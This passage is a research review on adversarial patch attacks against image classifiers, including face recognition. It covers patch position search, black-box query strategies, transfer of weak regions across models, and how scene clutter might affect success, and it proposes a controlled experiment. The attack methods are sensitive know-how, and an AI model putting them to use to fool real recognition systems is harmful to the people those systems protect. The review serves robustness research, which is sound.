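In the MNIST attack by McCoyd and colleagues, patches worked at an average of 41 out of 529 positions on the vulnerable digits. For a digit with exactly 41 such positions, ten random tries would find one 55% of the time, and thirty tries would find one 91% of the time. The attacker has to compute a new patch for each try, but doesn't need to test all 529 positions.

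The positions where a patch works are often close together, so once an attacker has found one, others are easier to find. The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where a system matches a photograph to one of many known people. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) tried finished patches at every permitted position on the face. The patches worked mainly near the position they were computed for, and the system's confidence in the wrong identity fell as they moved away from it.

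Their own attack searched for the patch's pattern and position together, using queries to the target system and gradients from other models. They kept the patch off the eyes, nose and mouth. Depending on the system, 43% to 58% of the patches ended up between the eyebrows and 25% to 40% on the much larger forehead. The area between the eyebrows is close to features that identify a face, which probably explains why so many patches ended up there.

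They also compared their attack with older ones on three systems. These are average success rates over untargeted and targeted attacks.

| What the attack changes | Average success |
|---|---|
| Position of a ready-made sticker | 39.0% |
| Pattern at a fixed position, by queries | 46.8% |
| Pattern and position in turn | 55.1% |
| Pattern and position together | 65.6% |

Changing both the patch's pattern and its position worked better than changing either one alone. The attack that changed both needed 11 to 77 queries on average, while the one that changed only the pattern needed about 2,000 to 3,200. The attacks also produce their patterns differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of position.

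Weak regions can be similar across models. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, placed the same sticker at different positions on 100 face photographs and recorded where it fooled each of four classifiers. The successful positions formed clusters, and the clusters for different classifiers partly overlapped. An attacker can therefore find promising regions on their own model, then refine the position on the target with only a few queries.

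In the same study, unoptimised cartoon stickers did better than LaVAN patches and random noise when the attack could change only the position. With a long enough search for a position, even a harmless pattern can therefore cause errors.

A harmless patch can also guide the search. *InfraQR* (2026), which attacks infrared image models, first tests candidate positions with a plain grey square on a model the attacker can access, then fixes the most sensitive position and computes the adversarial pattern there. This method needs no gradients until the position is fixed, but it selects places where covering the image most affects the model, which may not be where an adversarial pattern works best. The paper also uses the chosen position for all the rival patches, so that differences in success would come mainly from the patterns.

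## Does a cluttered scene make a patch more or less effective?

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of clutter on a patch attack against a classifier. Experiments with harmless objects and backgrounds suggest that clutter often makes the main object harder to recognise, which should help small patches cause errors. It is less certain whether clutter also helps a patch make the classifier predict the attacker's target class.

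Clutter is everything in the scene other than the main object and the patch. Researchers could measure it by the number of other objects, the share of the picture that the main object fills, and the amount of background texture, such as the density of edges. These tend to change together in ordinary photographs. For example, when a photographer steps back to include more objects, the main object fills less of the picture.

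### The tabletop demonstration

The direct evidence from 2017 is the tabletop scene described earlier, which contained a banana and a notebook. When Brown and colleagues added their printed sticker, VGG16's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

The photographs show that the sticker can work with two other objects in view. We can't tell whether the notebook made any difference, because there is no matching photograph without it. The classifier had little confidence in the notebook even before the sticker was added, since all classes other than "banana" shared 3% of the confidence.

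The attack also succeeded by too wide a margin to reveal a small effect of clutter. A confidence of 99% means that the toaster score was at least 4.6 units above the banana score, because ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. If clutter had reduced that gap by two or three units, VGG16 would still have classified the image as a toaster. A video adds more views of the same table, but its frames are not independent trials.

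Brown and colleagues' main experiment used 400 random ImageNet photographs for each patch size, mixing simple and cluttered scenes without comparing them. The average success rate therefore can't show whether clutter helps or hinders the patch. For example, if a fifth of the photographs were cluttered, a 90% average could come from 92.5% success on simple scenes and 80% on cluttered ones, or from 87.5% on simple scenes and 100% on cluttered ones.

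### How clutter could help

Clutter may weaken the evidence for the true class. If the main object is smaller, or its surroundings look like evidence for another class, the patch needs less influence to change the prediction. In the averaging model from earlier, this means a lower m, the average amount by which each clean cell favours the true class over the target.

In the table, the simple scenes keep the earlier assumptions. In the cluttered scenes, clutter halves m in every picture.

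| Cells under the patch | Coverage | Success, simple scenes | Success, cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 25.5% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

Clutter doubles the success rate of the two smallest patches and makes no difference to the largest, which already works on every picture. An experiment with only large patches could therefore fail to show the effect.

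### How clutter could hinder a targeted attack

Other objects in the scene may also compete with the target class. If a photo shows a keyboard next to a computer mouse, a patch meant to make the network answer "toaster" may instead yield "keyboard", since that is also a plausible label. A targeted attack would then have failed, but an untargeted one would have succeeded because the answer is no longer "mouse".

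This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose the correct class, "mouse", scores 10, while "keyboard" scores 8 and "toaster" scores 2. A patch that only raises the toaster score has to lift it above 10, which also puts it above 8. As long as the network classifies the picture correctly without the patch, every other class already scores below the correct one and doesn't make the patch's task harder.

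A rival object matters when the patch also lowers the true class's score, for example by covering the mouse. If the patch cuts the "mouse" score to 6 and raises "toaster" to 7, the classifier outputs "toaster" when the scene has no keyboard, but "keyboard" when the scene has one that scores above 7. Rivals should therefore hinder targeted attacks mainly when the patch is on the object or its pattern suppresses the true class.

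Competing classes in a cluttered scene matter more if success requires high confidence. A target class that leads one other class by 3 logits has 95.3% confidence. If it leads three classes by 3 logits each, its confidence is 87.0%, which is below a 90% threshold even though the target still ranks first.

### Other objects in ImageNet photographs

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so patch researchers have been able to compare cluttered and uncluttered scenes for years. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people to label every object in 10,000 validation images and found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of them (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020). *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites a higher estimate, 30%, from a sample of 1,000 images. In an extreme case from *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's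 Favourite Dataset* (2024), a photograph labelled "mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes.

Tsipras and colleagues tested networks on pictures without patches and found that they were about 10 points less accurate when the pictures had several objects. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the picture as correct. The extra objects had mostly changed which object the networks named, which supports the idea that objects compete for the networks' prediction.

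Clutter also creates a problem for untargeted success rates. If a patch covers the mouse and the network outputs "keyboard", that label is correct for the picture, but the experimenter counts it as an error. Such cases are common even without patches. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' errors to missing labels for other objects. Clutter could therefore raise the untargeted success rate even if the adversarial pattern has no effect. Measuring how often this happens would require a grey control patch.

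For *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues had annotators compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical examples of its class and mark differences, such as the presence of another object, a small main object or an unusual background. Most of the 209 models tested did poorly on images that differed mainly by having multiple objects, but did well on those that differed mainly in background.

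These labels would allow a quick first test. Kimhi and colleagues released PatchMap's predictions for each image and position, but reported success only for all images combined. Their preprint describes predictions for all 50,000 validation images, and the later journal version uses a smaller set of 2,000. At the rate Tsipras and colleagues found, about 10,800 images in the full set and 430 in the smaller one would contain objects from several classes. Even the smaller set would be enough to detect a difference in patch success of around ten points. It would not prove that clutter caused the difference, since photographs with several objects also differ in other ways.

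Research on attacks that change the whole picture has a similar gap. Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* that attacks using a generator network against classifiers overwhelmingly focus on pictures with one dominant object.

### Changing the background behind an object

The background affects how well a classifier recognizes an object even when there is no adversarial patch. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". ResNet-50 was right 82.3% of the time when the new background came from a picture of the same class and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. Both sets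 of pictures were cut and pasted, so editing marks don't explain the difference.

Some backgrounds caused many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This rate comes from trying many backgrounds for each object, just as a patch's best-position figure comes from trying many positions. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

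In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the mismatch between object and background in small steps. They combined objects from 918 classes with 260 backgrounds, placed the objects at random, and tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked each combination by how differently the classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the best matches to the worst, depending on the model. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they accounted for the object's size and position and the difficulty of each object and background.

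When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain black, plain white or random noise, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Six models could also name the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time. Familiar surroundings therefore help a classifier identify the true class, and clearing a desk around a computer mouse might make the mouse easier to attack. Mismatched nature backgrounds mostly lowered accuracy, but some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, raised it.

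These results support the premise that a scene can lower m, but they don't show how much this affects patches. A drop in accuracy comes from pictures that the network no longer classifies correctly, whereas untargeted success is measured only on pictures that it still classifies correctly without the patch. The results don't include how far the margin fell on those pictures.

### Crowding

Studies of crowding, a term from research on human vision, test whether nearby objects make a non-adversarial object harder to recognise without covering it. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small convolutional networks to recognise isolated handwritten digits, then put other characters beside the digits. Accuracy fell as they added characters or moved them closer.

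Printed letters in decorative typefaces harmed recognition more than handwritten digits did, although they looked less like the digit to be recognised. The letters had about twice as many white pixels and more edges, which suggests that texture can interfere with recognition without resembling the object. Training on digits with neighbouring characters helped only when the test used the same arrangement.

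*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi, 2019) tested larger networks on eight letters. One neighbouring letter cut a small network's accuracy from 97% to 35% or less. DenseNet-121 was far more resistant. One version identified 96.1% of isolated letters, 89.5% of letters with a neighbour in the lower half of the surrounding area, and 95.3% of letters with a neighbour in the upper half.

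When DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 misclassified a letter, they output the neighbouring letter hardly more often than any other. This is evidence against simple rivalry, whereas the ImageNet results support it. Training probably explains the difference. Lonnqvist and colleagues always showed the letter in the same place during training, so training did not reward the networks for recognising letters elsewhere. ImageNet classifiers learn to recognise objects in many positions.

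Crowding could also weaken the attack. The network has to respond to the patch too, and nearby objects might interfere with the patch's features, as they do with a digit's. Clutter would then help the attack when it is near the main object and hinder it when it is near the patch. No one seems to have tested this. Universal patches may be less sensitive to nearby objects because their makers train them against many surroundings.

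### Scenes in physical tests and detector studies

In recent physical evaluations, researchers have treated the scene as important but haven't isolated the effect of clutter. Yuan and Zhang list scene context among the conditions that affect a patch. They tested 28 driving scenes and the 59 object scenes described earlier, and found that success varied substantially between scenes. But they changed the camera's position rather than the contents of the scene. Moving a camera back makes the patch and the main object smaller in the image and brings more of the surroundings into view, so the fall in success with distance can't be attributed to clutter.

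The other evidence concerns object detectors. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested patches meant to stop YOLOv2 from recognising a vase. The detector often reported a "bottle" even when there was no patch, because it was labelling other things in the scene. Counting every unexpected label as an effect of the patch would have overstated the attack's success.

Clutter may also help a defender notice an attack. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a system that checks whether each object reported by the detector Faster R-CNN fits the rest of the scene. For instance, a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing might be an altered stop sign. As the number of objects in a scene increased, the system generally got worse at spotting attacks or stayed about the same, then improved. They suggest that a few extra objects mainly make each one smaller,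 while many objects provide enough context to expose the wrong label. These results measure how well the system notices attacks, not how often attacks fool Faster R-CNN.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would keep the patch, the main object, their positions and the coverage fixed while adding other objects in steps, such as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. These must not cover the main object or the patch. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which places one small coloured shape among 10 to 50 others, offers a template. For some tests, it keeps the main shape fixed and redraws the others 16 times, so that the effect of one unlucky arrangement isn't mistaken for the effect of their number.

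Each scene needs three versions: one without a patch, one with the adversarial patch and one with a grey patch of the same size in the same place. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) used white patches in this way for detectors. If E is the error rate with k added objects, the effect of clutter on the adversarial pattern is

[E_adversarial(k) − E_grey(k)] − [E_adversarial(0) − E_grey(0)]

A positive value means that clutter makes the patch's pattern more effective, beyond any errors caused by covering part of a busier scene. The experimenter should calculate it only for objects that the network classifies correctly at every step without a patch, so that every step uses the same objects. The possible explanations predict different results.

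| Effect of clutter | Any error | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens evidence for the true class | More often | More often |
| Adds rivals | More often or unchanged | Less often |
| Interferes with the patch | Less often | Less often |

Recording the classifier's wrong answers would show whether it is choosing one of the added objects. Further runs could shrink the main object without adding anything, or replace the added objects with scrambled texture that belongs to no class. The patch should succeed on about half the simple scenes, so that its success rate can rise or fall. Detecting a five-percentage-point change from a 50% success rate would take about 1,600 pictures per step if each step used a separate set of pictures. Reusing the same objects at every step should reduce that number.
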